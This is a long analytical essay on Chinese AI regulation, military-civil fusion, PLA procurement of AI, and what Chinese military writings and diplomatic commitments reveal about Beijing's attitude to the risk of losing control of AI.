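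Singer and Sheehan attribute the delay to the wider push for growth. Zhang Linghan, whose commentary appears in Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law Recent Developments* (2025), denies that the new wording made the law less urgent. She says the government wanted to coordinate a general law with narrower laws on data, algorithms and particular uses, and that bills often leave annual plans and return later. She is right that a bill's absence from an annual plan proves little. Still, this bill disappeared only months after DeepSeek's success. If confidence were all that mattered, renewed confidence should have brought tighter control. The weak economy may explain why it didn't.

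In March 2026 the legislature promised only further research on AI legislation in its annual report, China Daily reported. In May the State Council said it would accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but it did not include an AI law among the 14 drafts it planned to send to the legislature that year, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

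On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, similarly promised a "foundational" and comprehensive law, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, noted the next day that China still had no national AI law. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* adds that Wang wanted companies to disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities. He also promised regulatory sandboxes, which let companies experiment under looser rules. SBS interprets the announcement as a response to worldwide fears of losing control of AI, but a promise to speed up a law that has been pending since 2023 is only weak evidence of alarm.

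Chinese officials have preferred to regulate AI through narrow rules that they can write quickly rather than through a comprehensive law. The lack of such a law matters more for catastrophic risk than for censorship, because the July 2023 rules cover services offered to the public and exempt development work that stays inside a company. A model that escaped control during internal testing could therefore cause a catastrophe before the rules applied to it.

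### Tighter rules since 2025

In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator announced the first publicly known penalties against Chinese companies under the generative AI rules. Inspectors found that three companies had restarted services that regulators had ordered offline, without approval or adequate safeguards. Problems uncovered in the wider campaign included a site that cloned someone's voice without consent, others that produced pornography, and one that generated guides to exposing people's private information. In September 2025 China began requiring labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

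The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, put AI into national legislation without creating a separate AI law. According to People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, the law supports basic AI research and calls for better ethics rules, closer risk monitoring and stronger safety oversight. These provisions are too general to show which goal would take priority if they conflicted.

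The rules on human-like AI, which the CAC and four other departments issued in April 2026, are much more specific. They apply to companion chatbots and other services that simulate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, but not to customer service bots or ordinary question-answering. According to a University of Cologne blog, they are the world's first national regulation devoted to such services and treat emotional dependence as a risk in itself.

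China's rules for AI companion and emotional interaction services, which took effect on 15 July, require providers to assess a service's safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). Providers also may not generate content for minors that encourages unsafe behaviour or provokes extreme emotional reactions (Macau Post Daily, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026).

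By then Chinese companies had come close to the best American models, so Singer and Sheehan's theory predicts more control. The new rules fit that prediction, but a simpler explanation is that companion chatbots had become popular and some users were becoming dependent on them.

In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry went further and proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that they would cover models trained on "important data" if they have at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or rank among the world's top ten. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and ensure that AI "remains under human control". The controls could hurt Chinese companies, which are looking for customers abroad and training ever larger models.

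But the ministry also promised easier licensing for exports involving open-source AI. If it were mainly worried about terrorists obtaining powerful models, it would have little reason to relax controls on models that anyone can download. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that China has recently used the export-control list to gain leverage over other countries by identifying technologies it could withhold. That purpose fits the open-source provision better, because China can't withhold models that are already public.

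### What Beijing was protecting

Beijing's record suggests that it doesn't always put development first. The leadership destroyed profitable businesses, and regulators delayed chatbots while China was racing to catch up with the United States. We therefore can't infer from the development-first slogan that officials would reject every precaution that slows development.

The record is much weaker evidence of how Beijing views catastrophic risk. Regulators acted mostly on political dangers, such as companies growing too independent or citizens reading news the government disapproved of, though some rules also protected children and consumers. A government that thought catastrophic AI risk was absurd could have done all of this for the same reasons. Even in April 2023, when the CAC was at its most demanding, its draft contained nothing specific about biological weapons or loss of control. The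 CAC addressed those risks only later, in non-binding frameworks.

The same history gives some reason to doubt that China would mismanage the risk. Regulators already have a system for examining public AI services and have shown they will make companies wait. Sheehan tells ChinaTalk that this system prepares China about as well as any country for models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, if the Party comes to see those attacks as a threat comparable to forbidden content. For now, he says, companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content.

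## What was military-civil fusion, and how much fusion took place?

Military-civil fusion (军民融合, or MCF) is the Party's policy of getting companies and universities to work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It extends to the companies that need the CAC's approval for their chatbots. American officials have described MCF as already achieved, as if whatever a Chinese company invents belongs to the army. Chinese officials and defence experts have spent more time discussing why it was so hard to achieve.

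### What the policy was for

State-owned conglomerates have dominated China's defence industry for decades. They are slow and guard their monopolies. Much of the country's innovation in newer technologies happens in commercial companies that have little to do with them. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai describe military-civil fusion as a remedy for this separation in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021). The two sides would share people, money and inventions, so that economic growth would strengthen the PLA and military research would help the economy. The policy covers far more than AI, including infrastructure, logistics, space, the deep sea and mobilization for war.

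Kania and Laskai took Xi's attention to MCF as a sign of weakness, since a leader doesn't need a national strategy and a central commission to bring about something that is already happening. They wrote for the same think tank as Drexel and Kelley, and they thought the policy mattered, but they complained that Washington kept treating China's goal as if China had already achieved it.

### Forty years of attempts

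Air University's *Military-Civil Fusion Lexicon* explains that each generation of Party leaders has promoted some version of military-civil fusion under its own name. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) dates Deng Xiaoping's version, civil-military integration (军民结合), to 1978. It encouraged state weapons makers to produce civilian goods as well, to help the economy and make themselves more efficient.

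Getting civilian companies to supply the military was harder. In the 1990s and 2000s, private companies struggled to raise the money or build the skills that defence work required. The PLA's leaders kept buying from the state conglomerates even when a private company may have had something better, in some cases apparently because of bribes and old friendships.

Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion (MCF) in 2007, before Xi Jinping took power, but Xi gave the policy much higher status. The government included it in the five-year plan for 2016–20, and in 2017 Xi set up and headed a central commission to direct it, as Matt Ho recounts in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* (2020). In October 2017 the Party added MCF to its constitution as the last of seven strategies, which also included revitalizing the countryside and sustainable development.

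Xi also wants more from civilians than Deng did. Deng mainly asked the defence industry to help the civilian economy. Xi wants the army to be able to draw on the whole economy's technology, which matches his wider doctrine that development and security should support each other. The policy had been running, in one form or another, for about 45 years before ChatGPT was released.

### How the policy works

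The simplest measure is to advertise military projects publicly. Since 2015 the PLA has been moving towards public procurement platforms, where companies without military connections can find projects and bid for them.

A company that wants to develop or produce advanced weapons also needs a licence, the Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Certificate, and must meet strict secrecy rules. Getting the licences can take years and cost as much as 1 million yuan, or about $141,000. The rules exclude companies with foreign investors, including those from Hong Kong and Macau, and even companies whose Chinese owners have foreign spouses. Officials can make exceptions, but as written the rules shut out many of China's leading technology companies, whose AI the army presumably wants most. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 delisted from an American exchange and relisted in China, apparently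 in part to show its loyalty.

Joint laboratories and contests involve less commitment. Baidu set up a laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state company that makes military electronics, reportedly to work on AI for command and control. Baidu and iFlytek, a speech recognition company, helped organize a contest in which AI systems read text for military intelligence. A department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, sponsored the contest.

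Fusion has gone further in universities than in companies. Seven universities, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, have worked on weapons for decades. Kania and Laskai write that several hundred Chinese universities take military funding, teach military students, do defence research or have set up laboratories for it. The agency that oversees the defence industry has been bringing in more universities through "joint construction" programmes.

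Chinese planners borrowed parts of military-civil fusion from the United States. The Central Military Commission ran competitions in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and opened an office in Shenzhen to find commercial technology, similar to the Pentagon's office for Silicon Valley. Chinese scholars also use the term "military-civil fusion" for the American system, which they regard as the most fused in the world. Chinese state media often claim that 85 percent of the American military's core technology comes from the private sector. Accurate or not, the claim suggests that Chinese planners saw fusion as a normal feature of a strong country and thought China was catching up.

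### Must Chinese companies share their technology with the army?

In October 2019 Vice President Mike Pence said that, "by law and presidential fiat", companies in China, including private and foreign ones, "must share their technologies with the Chinese military". In January 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told an audience in San Francisco that researchers as well as companies "must—I repeat, must—under penalty of law" give the PLA their technology. The investor Peter Thiel claimed that a constitutional amendment "mandates that all research done in China be shared" with the PLA.

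If the three men were right, a Chinese laboratory that built a dangerous model could not lawfully keep it from the army, and its promises to restrict the model would mean little. The claim therefore matters for catastrophic risk, though none of them was discussing that risk.

Kania and Laskai looked for the law and couldn't find it. Thiel seems to have confused the Party's constitution, which binds only Party members, with the national constitution, which didn't mention military-civil fusion. Even the Party's constitution only lists military-civil fusion as a strategy to implement.

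Several national laws impose broad duties. Under the National Defence Law of 1997, anyone who "refuses to perform national defense obligations" faces legal consequences, and the National Security Law of 2015 obliges citizens and companies to safeguard national security. The Cybersecurity Law and the National Intelligence Law have similarly vague provisions. An official could stretch this language to demand technology from a company, but none of these laws sets up a system in which companies routinely hand over their inventions.

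China's legislature put a law specifically for MCF on its agenda in March 2012 and had introduced a draft by the autumn of 2018, but the draft made little progress in 2019 and 2020. Chinese experts often named the lack of such a law as an obstacle, because companies and the military had no settled rules on intellectual property or on transferring technology between them. That complaint would make little sense if the compulsory system Pence described had existed.

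Kania and Laskai concede that the Chinese state doesn't need a law to make a company give up a technology. The army or the government can apply pressure outside the law if it wants the technology badly enough, and the company can't count on a court or a newspaper to defend it. In a CNAS commentary (2021) on the report, they add that Chinese companies have several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military.

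Companies have sometimes resisted official demands. When the CAC asked Didi for user data, the company hesitated, then handed the data over as paper printouts. Alibaba and Tencent initially refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring programme. But neither demand came from the army, and both disputes predate the crackdown of 2020–22. Companies would probably be more reluctant to refuse now.

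Kania and Laskai's better argument is that coercion can't achieve the policy's purpose. Although the state can seize a particular invention, it can't easily force thousands of companies to cooperate for years on a complicated weapon. America's F-35 fighter, for example, has nearly 1,900 suppliers. In practice, central and local governments have relied much more on money and easier access than on threats.

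So Pence and Pompeo were wrong about the law but closer to the truth about the state's power. For someone worried about a dangerous model, that power matters more than the law, because a laboratory probably couldn't keep such a model from a determined PLA. That is a reason to worry about how the PLA would use it, whether or not Chinese leaders fear a catastrophe.

The mistake about the law also affected US policy. In May 2020 the Trump administration barred Chinese students and researchers with ties to MCF, which it defined as actions to "acquire and divert foreign technologies". Kania and Laskai point out that this definition describes technology transfer in general and has little to do with the core of MCF. The administration also justified its attempt to ban TikTok partly by calling the company an "active" participant in MCF, but it produced little evidence for this.

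### How much fusion was there by 2020?

By Kania and Laskai's count, Chinese governments and investors set up more than 35 funds for companies involved in military-civil fusion between 2015 and 2020, with anticipated funding of over $68.5 billion. The Pentagon's unit for buying commercial technology had a budget of $44 million in 2019, so the gap looks enormous.

But the anticipated total may exceed what was actually raised, because Chinese officials often announce what they hope to raise rather than what they have. Most state financing vehicles in China also expect outside investors to provide about two-thirds of the money. If that ratio held here, the state's own share would have been nearer $23 billion, spread over several years. Some funds apparently didn't spend what they raised, and some may have passed money to the state-owned arms makers whose dominance the policy was trying to reduce.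 The total is therefore good evidence of how much officials wanted MCF, but not of how much they achieved.

Licences measure participation more directly. At the start of 2016, about 1,000 private companies held the certificate for weapons research and production, only about 300 more than in 2010. This undercounts the companies involved, because many kinds of military work don't require that certificate. According to a 2018 report, around 2,300 private companies held a different permit for making military equipment. Adding the two figures would probably count many companies twice.

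Chinese experts estimated that 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did defence work as of 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles. The estimate for 2010 was less than 1 percent. These figures may be too low, because companies with business abroad have reason not to disclose military work. They also count every company equally, although one large AI laboratory could matter more to the PLA than a hundred component makers.

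Few private companies took part, because civilian customers usually paid better and the licences were a nuisance. Alibaba, Tencent and others with foreign customers also risked their reputations by working openly with the PLA. The protected position of the big state companies was also a main reason private companies stayed away. Xi attacked corruption in the military but largely gave up on reforming those state companies.

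Other American analysts emphasize what the policy has achieved. Lee (2025) concludes in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* that it has accelerated the PLA's modernization. Kania herself, in testimony published as *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023), told a congressional commission that MCF was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States. These judgements don't necessarily contradict the low numbers. The PLA could gain a good deal from a few capable suppliers in drones, satellites and robotics, where Kania and Laskai also saw some success, even if most of the technology sector took no part in MCF.

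### Who sold AI to the PLA in 2023 and 2024?

In September 2025, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published better evidence about AI. They collected 2,857 public notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, which also extracted details such as bidders and prices. They checked a sample by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, to include drones, virtual reality, logistics systems and smart manufacturing as well as language and vision models.

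The notices listed 1,560 winners. The researchers examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts and sorted them by the ownership they reported. A "nontraditional vendor" is a company that doesn't report being state-owned.

| Type of supplier | Number among the 338 | Total disclosed value | Average disclosed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
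| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers still came from the old defence establishment, as state companies or research institutions with defence ties. CETC won 90 contracts, more than any other state company. But nontraditional vendors made up more than 70 percent of the 338 vendors and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Their contracts were small, so they received only about a quarter of the disclosed money.

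About two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was pushing MCF hard. McFaul and colleagues do not credit the policy for this growth. Chinese technology companies of every kind multiplied in those years, and some of these vendors would have existed anyway.

The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech processing and translation system. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek until iFlytek sold its shares, after which iFlytek executives were the ultimate owners.

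Sichuan Tengden, a drone company founded in 2016, comes closest to what the policy's designers wanted. It sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system. But the state did much to create Tengden. Its founder had been a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested in it.

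Universities without a traditional military role also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15, and Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates fake targets for drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank had rated a low risk for defence ties, won five. The researchers stress that these contracts had clear military uses and were not basic research.

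The estimate that only 2 percent of China's private high-tech companies did defence work is compatible with the CSET study, which measured how many of the army's AI suppliers were outside the state sector. The army can buy from 243 such suppliers while almost every other technology company in the country sells it nothing. The study does weaken the older picture of an army that could buy only from its own conglomerates, at least for smaller AI contracts.

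The dataset can't show how far fusion has gone overall. It leaves out classified contracts, which probably include some of the most important ones, and is missing a set of notices from early 2023. Ownership is also unclear, and the researchers think many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, while China's military spending is probably several hundred billion dollars a year, so a single secret programme could be worth more than everything in the dataset.

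### Do official texts still use the term?

Chinese officials, at least at the top, have mostly stopped using the term "military-civil fusion" (MCF). The premier mentioned it in every annual report to the legislature from 2014 to 2019 but left it out in 2020, as Ho noticed at the time. By February 2021 the term had "all but disappeared from official documents", according to Defense One's *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021). Xi didn't use it in his report to the Party Congress in October 2022 either. According to the Pentagon's annual report on China, excerpted in *US Report on China*, provincial officials in charge of MCF were already avoiding the name in the months before the Congress.

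A longer phrase, usually translated as "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", replaced the term MCF. Janes, a defence publisher, quotes a Party communiqué that used the longer phrase while setting out military goals for the following years. Xi had already used a version of it alongside MCF in 2017. Party theorists explained then that building such a system was the end goal of MCF, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

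Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration and Building of China's Strategic Power*, writes that Beijing shelved military-civil fusion by the end of the 2010s because of foreign criticism. He considers its successor a bigger and bolder plan to unite the most strategic parts of the economy, technology and national security. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, which starts from the five-year plan of March 2026, argues in its summary that Beijing stopped talking about the strategy but kept pursuing it. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* reports that Party documents from late 2025 still describe a system that combines economic progress with military strength.

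Companies have been hiding the old name too. *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (The Wire China, 2024) found 18 companies whose shareholders included a state fund with "military-civil fusion" in its Chinese name. All 18 had deleted those characters or replaced them with asterisks in their recent shareholder reports. The most likely explanation is that the name had become a liability abroad, especially because American officials were using it to justify restrictions. CSET's researchers say the reasons for the term's decline are unclear, though they agree that Beijing's goals for the defence sector haven't changed.

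The rebranding makes the policy harder for outsiders to follow and invites suspicion, but the secrecy is not evidence of recklessness about AI. The old name was drawing sanctions, so the Party had reason to drop it whether it was buying AI, rockets or underwater robots.

Cheung also sees the new strategy as part of a continuing shift towards putting national security ahead of economic development. This fits poorly with the usual Western case, which combines the development slogan with MCF even though, on his reading, the two policies have somewhat different priorities.

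### Ambition, and what it leaves open

MCF leaves little doubt about Beijing's military ambition. Chinese leaders returned repeatedly to the problem it addresses for more than forty years, and Xi personally backed efforts to solve it. The PLA's procurement also reflects this ambition. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which sought AI for work such as command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Even if the fusion is uneven, the PLA clearly wants AI across its operations and is willing to buy it from new suppliers.

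None of this shows what Chinese leaders think about catastrophic AI risk. A government that thought AI might escape human control would still want its army to have access to the country's best engineers if it also thought it might have to fight the United States. It might want this even more if it expected the United States to have such AI first. Governments employed physicists to work on nuclear weapons, but that was not evidence that they thought nuclear war was harmless. MCF also covers logistics and the deep sea, and it was never designed as a statement about the dangers of AI.

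If the PLA's contracts asked for systems that fire without human approval, or told suppliers to skip testing, that would be some evidence of indifference. A few contract titles in CSET's dataset are mild evidence of concern instead. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI by trial and error, and to build an environment for verifying it. CSET's researchers think this was probably meant to test how robust certain systems are. But any army wants weapons that work, so a contract like this shows concern about malfunctions and is very little evidence of concern about losing control of AI altogether.

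MCF is more relevant to whether China would mismanage the risk than to whether it dismisses it. A model built only for the PLA would presumably never go through the CAC's checks, because the 2023 rules cover only services offered to the public. If MCF works, more companies and universities, many of them young and small, will build such systems under contracts that outsiders can't see. One of these systems could cause a serious accident even if everyone in the Politburo believed the warnings about loss of control.

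## Does military use of AI show indifference to losing control of it?

The PLA wants to use AI in nearly everything it does, but its officers may still worry about losing control of it. Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics have published thousands of articles and commentaries on AI in war, and many discuss how it could go wrong. China has also taken formal positions on nuclear weapons and on weapons that choose their own targets. Both the writings and the formal positions are evidence against indifference in the PLA, though the formal positions are weaker evidence than they seem.

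### What "intelligentized" warfare means

Chinese doctrine divides the army's modernization into three overlapping stages. Stokes (2024) told a congressional commission that mechanization means fielding modern equipment and informatization means connecting it to networks such as GPS. The third stage, intelligentization (智能化), means adding AI. By then the army's weapons should be producing more information than people can handle, so it needs AI to sort the information and run some of the weapons.

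In 2017, Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. Liu Guozhi, a general then prominent in military science, called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. But Bresnick writes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) that the PLA has never published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and he thinks the PLA's definitions are vague on purpose.

The army's research gives a better idea of what it wants from AI. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found that most of this research concerns the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it, in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the American think tank RAND. PLA researchers are working on AI that spots small targets, identifies radar jamming, predicts what an enemy drone is about to do, and plans a missile's path. Two authors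 from an air defence brigade described a system that keeps a live list of targets, works out which weapons could hit each one, and assigns the strikes by itself.

Drone swarms are another priority. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that researchers had tested software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. Much of the rest is more routine. Army, navy and air force units already use AI to manage warehouses, and researchers want it to predict when equipment will break down. Wang and colleagues found many reports of AI in logistics, but found that the PLA's publications on faster battlefield decisions and cooperating machines mostly described concepts.

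### Why an army in a race might accept unsafe AI

The usual argument is that a military in a hurry will field systems it doesn't fully understand. AI kill chains are built for speed, and a commander who waits for a person to approve every shot may lose to one who doesn't. Waldersee's Reuters report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, describes governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each would like restrictions but fears being the only one to accept them.

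Drones can also lose contact with their operators. An enemy can jam the radio link, and long-range links hardly work under water. Some of the Chinese authors Bresnick read therefore recommend giving the machines more autonomy. An army that expects heavy jamming has an obvious reason to want a drone that continues alone instead of abandoning its mission, and China would have that reason even if it were not racing anyone.

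Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. When armies hide their failures from enemies, they also hide them from engineers elsewhere who might have learned from them. Chinese experts who openly criticize the PLA may damage their careers, and Bresnick warns that even authors who work for the PLA may not know about its latest systems.

Third, several of Bresnick's authors complain that China lacks standards for testing intelligent weapons. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and the tests are expensive and can be dangerous. Testing a single drone isn't enough either, because a swarm can fail in ways that one drone can't.

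China also hasn't fought a war in more than four decades, so its military AI has to learn partly from exercises that are less intense than combat. Researchers at a naval academy note that the military still keeps some of its data on paper. Even a conscientious army could send a weapon into conditions that its software wasn't trained for.

This argument has force, but it mainly supports the claim that China would mismanage AI risk, since officers who feared accidents would face the same problems. What officers write for one another can help show whether they care about the risk.

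### What Chinese military authors write about AI that fails

Bresnick, who also worked on the study of PLA contracts, searched a large Chinese database for journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that combined AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". He read 130 relevant articles and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Authors from the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12. The rest were by people who had other affiliations or gave none.

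The authors were enthusiastic about AI but didn't trust it. They complained that machine learning is a "black box" whose reasoning no one can inspect, that it performs badly in situations missing from its training data, and that an enemy can fool it with inputs designed to cause errors. They worried about machines killing civilians or friendly troops. At least one called for caution in applying AI to war.

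Some also worried that humans may not be able to control AI systems completely, which Bresnick records as a possible danger to society, and that losing control of a system could escalate a conflict. But control was one of many worries. Bresnick gives eight examples of authors worrying that AI systems' decisions can't be explained and only two of authors worrying about whether people can control them. These examples aren't a count of all the articles, but they suggest that control got less attention than explainability.

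Most of the authors also thought that AI and related technologies could make wars between great powers more likely or harder to contain. In CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick says that many Chinese defence experts fear "rapid, uncontrollable, and potentially catastrophic" escalation, even to nuclear war. This is a catastrophic AI risk, although it could happen without an AI system escaping anyone's control, for example if a general panicked over a false alarm.

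Despite all this, they seemed to favour building the weapons, because they thought AI gave China its best chance of winning a future war. This looks much more like ranking the risk of losing control below military advantage than dismissing it.

The RAND study is less reassuring. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news stories and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025, including research from 16 journals in which PLA researchers often publish. They found officers and researchers worrying about AI "hallucinations", hidden backdoors, and commanders who see only the options an AI system shows them. One group of authors warned that AI makes mistakes so unlike human ones that users may overlook them. Liu Kui, of an army command college in Nanjing, wrote that because AI can't take responsibility for its actions, its users need clear rules about who is accountable.

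But Wang and colleagues found very little about AI that acts outside human control, AI that helps spread weapons of mass destruction, or escalation. They don't know why. PLA researchers may not be interested in these dangers, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilian experts.

The two studies seem to contradict each other on escalation. I suspect a search method explains more of the difference than any loss of interest among Chinese authors after 2022.

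Bresnick's search terms included nuclear weapons and strategic stability, so the results were bound to include people who worry about nuclear war. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on engineering journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, where an essay on humans losing control of AI would be out of place. For some articles, they could read only the abstract or a summary.

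The lack of discussion of loss of control in the RAND sample is therefore slight evidence that PLA researchers neglect the problem. The evidence would be stronger if journals on strategy and military ethics didn't discuss it either.

### What China has promised about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Han and Yang's Chinese-language account for the state news agency Xinhua contains the same commitment. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

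The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves both countries free to use AI in early-warning systems, intelligence and conventional weapons. A leader who ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles would not have violated the statement. Some of Bresnick's authors had warned about this sort of danger, arguing that AI whose reasoning no one can explain is risky in early-warning systems as well as in nuclear command.

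The American readout adds that the two leaders stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". Neither Han and Yang's account nor the English version on the website of China's Ministry of Commerce, *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), includes this line. China may not have objected to it, but its published accounts commit it only to the nuclear point.

Both countries also gave up little by making the commitment. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Sullivan said neither country had been about to give AI that control. A government that cared only about its own survival would still want to decide for itself whether to use its nuclear weapons.

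### Autonomous weapons and the military AI summits

China has endorsed a legally binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons but defines them narrowly. *China's Position on Autonomous Weapons* lists the five features that China proposed in 2018. To meet the definition, a weapon must be lethal, carry out its whole task without human intervention, be impossible to stop once activated, kill regardless of the circumstances or target, and be able to learn by itself from its surroundings.

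China later used similar features to separate "unacceptable" weapons from "acceptable" ones. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* interprets this to mean that a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable. On that reading, a drone that chose its own victims would escape a ban on unacceptable weapons if it had a working off switch, although lesser rules might still apply to it. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, so the ban would barely restrict the PLA.

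Even so, two of the features Chinese diplomats singled out come close to describing loss of control: nobody can stop the machine, and it changes its own behaviour by learning. The diplomats plainly understood the danger, but they proposed a ban that would cover hardly any of the weapons likely to cause it.

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty whose members decide by consensus. China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the convention a crucial platform for discussing these weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) blames those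 two countries, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names Israel as another opponent of binding rules. Because these sources attribute the opposition to other countries, the weak result is poor evidence about China.

A separate series of summits covers responsible military AI more generally. More than 50 countries endorsed the declaration from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS (2026). Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsing countries, and both China and the United States declined to endorse it.

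Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays one commentator's unofficial explanation that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use". If this is right, China's refusal to join shows little about whether the PLA wants control over its machines. But a government might also object to vague wording because it dislikes any commitment.

### Do the journals affect what the army buys?

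A sceptic could reply that none of these articles matters, because generals, not the professors who write them, decide which weapons to buy. Bresnick does not claim that the writers he studies have influence, and Wang and colleagues warn that academic work may not represent what the PLA does in practice.

The gap between the two groups is probably smaller than that. Engineers in the defence industry wrote more than a quarter of Bresnick's 59 articles, and a laboratory at CETC, the state electronics company, is among the most common affiliations. The PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues examined also cover much of what the journals describe. But this overlap shows only that the PLA shares the authors' hopes, and it might still ignore their warnings when it writes its contracts.

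The articles have one advantage over official statements, because Chinese specialists writing in Chinese for other specialists have less reason to reassure foreigners. An earlier CSET study, of 58 articles from 2016 to 2020, used experts' writing partly because critics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". But an engineer who says that a technology isn't ready may be hoping for money to improve it. Censorship, on the other hand, probably makes the published criticism milder than what the specialists say in private.

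### Does a Party army want obedient machines?

The PLA serves the Communist Party, which has always cared whether its soldiers will obey and ought to care whether its machines will too. A weapon that nobody can correct is useless for keeping the Party in power and might threaten it. China's leaders could therefore insist on strict control without having thought about human extinction.

China's military use of AI could plausibly show indifference to losing control of it, but the evidence is thin. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", even though civilian regulators were writing rules about political content at the time. They suggest that the PLA may assume any AI it uses will be politically reliable. That assumption would be a poor safeguard, because a model that avoids every forbidden topic can still misidentify a target.

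The Party's distrust of its own officers might even lead it to rely on AI more. The PLA uses the term "five incapables" for things its officers struggle to do, such as judging a situation or making decisions on their own. Wang and colleagues think the army may turn to advanced AI to make up for these weaknesses. An officer who can't judge a situation alone would struggle to overrule an AI system's assessment of it. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, however, Bresnick says the PLA's centralized decision-making may prevent it from making full use of such systems.

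### What evidence would settle it?

Outsiders can't verify China's promises, because they can't inspect the software in its nuclear command system or tell from a photograph of a drone whether its off switch works. The most useful evidence would come from cases in which keeping control would require the PLA to give up something, such as speed, money or a weapon it badly wants.

How the PLA tests autonomous weapons and responds to failures could show whether it cares about losing control of them. A published rule that every such weapon must pass independent tests would be some evidence of concern, but an indifferent army could publish one too. Delaying a weapon because it had failed a test, or withdrawing one after an accident, would be much stronger evidence. Fielding a swarm that the PLA's own testers had called uncontrollable would be strong evidence of indifference.

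The technical requirements in contracts might also show what a drone must do when it loses contact with its operator, whether a person must approve each strike, and whether the supplier must prove that an order to stop will work. One person can't separately approve the targets of 200 drones in a fast attack, so the ability to recall a swarm may be the only real human control left. Wang and colleagues recommend following field tests, exercises and deployments to see which ideas from the journals reach the battlefield. Observers could also check the exercises for failed recalls and for changes made afterwards.

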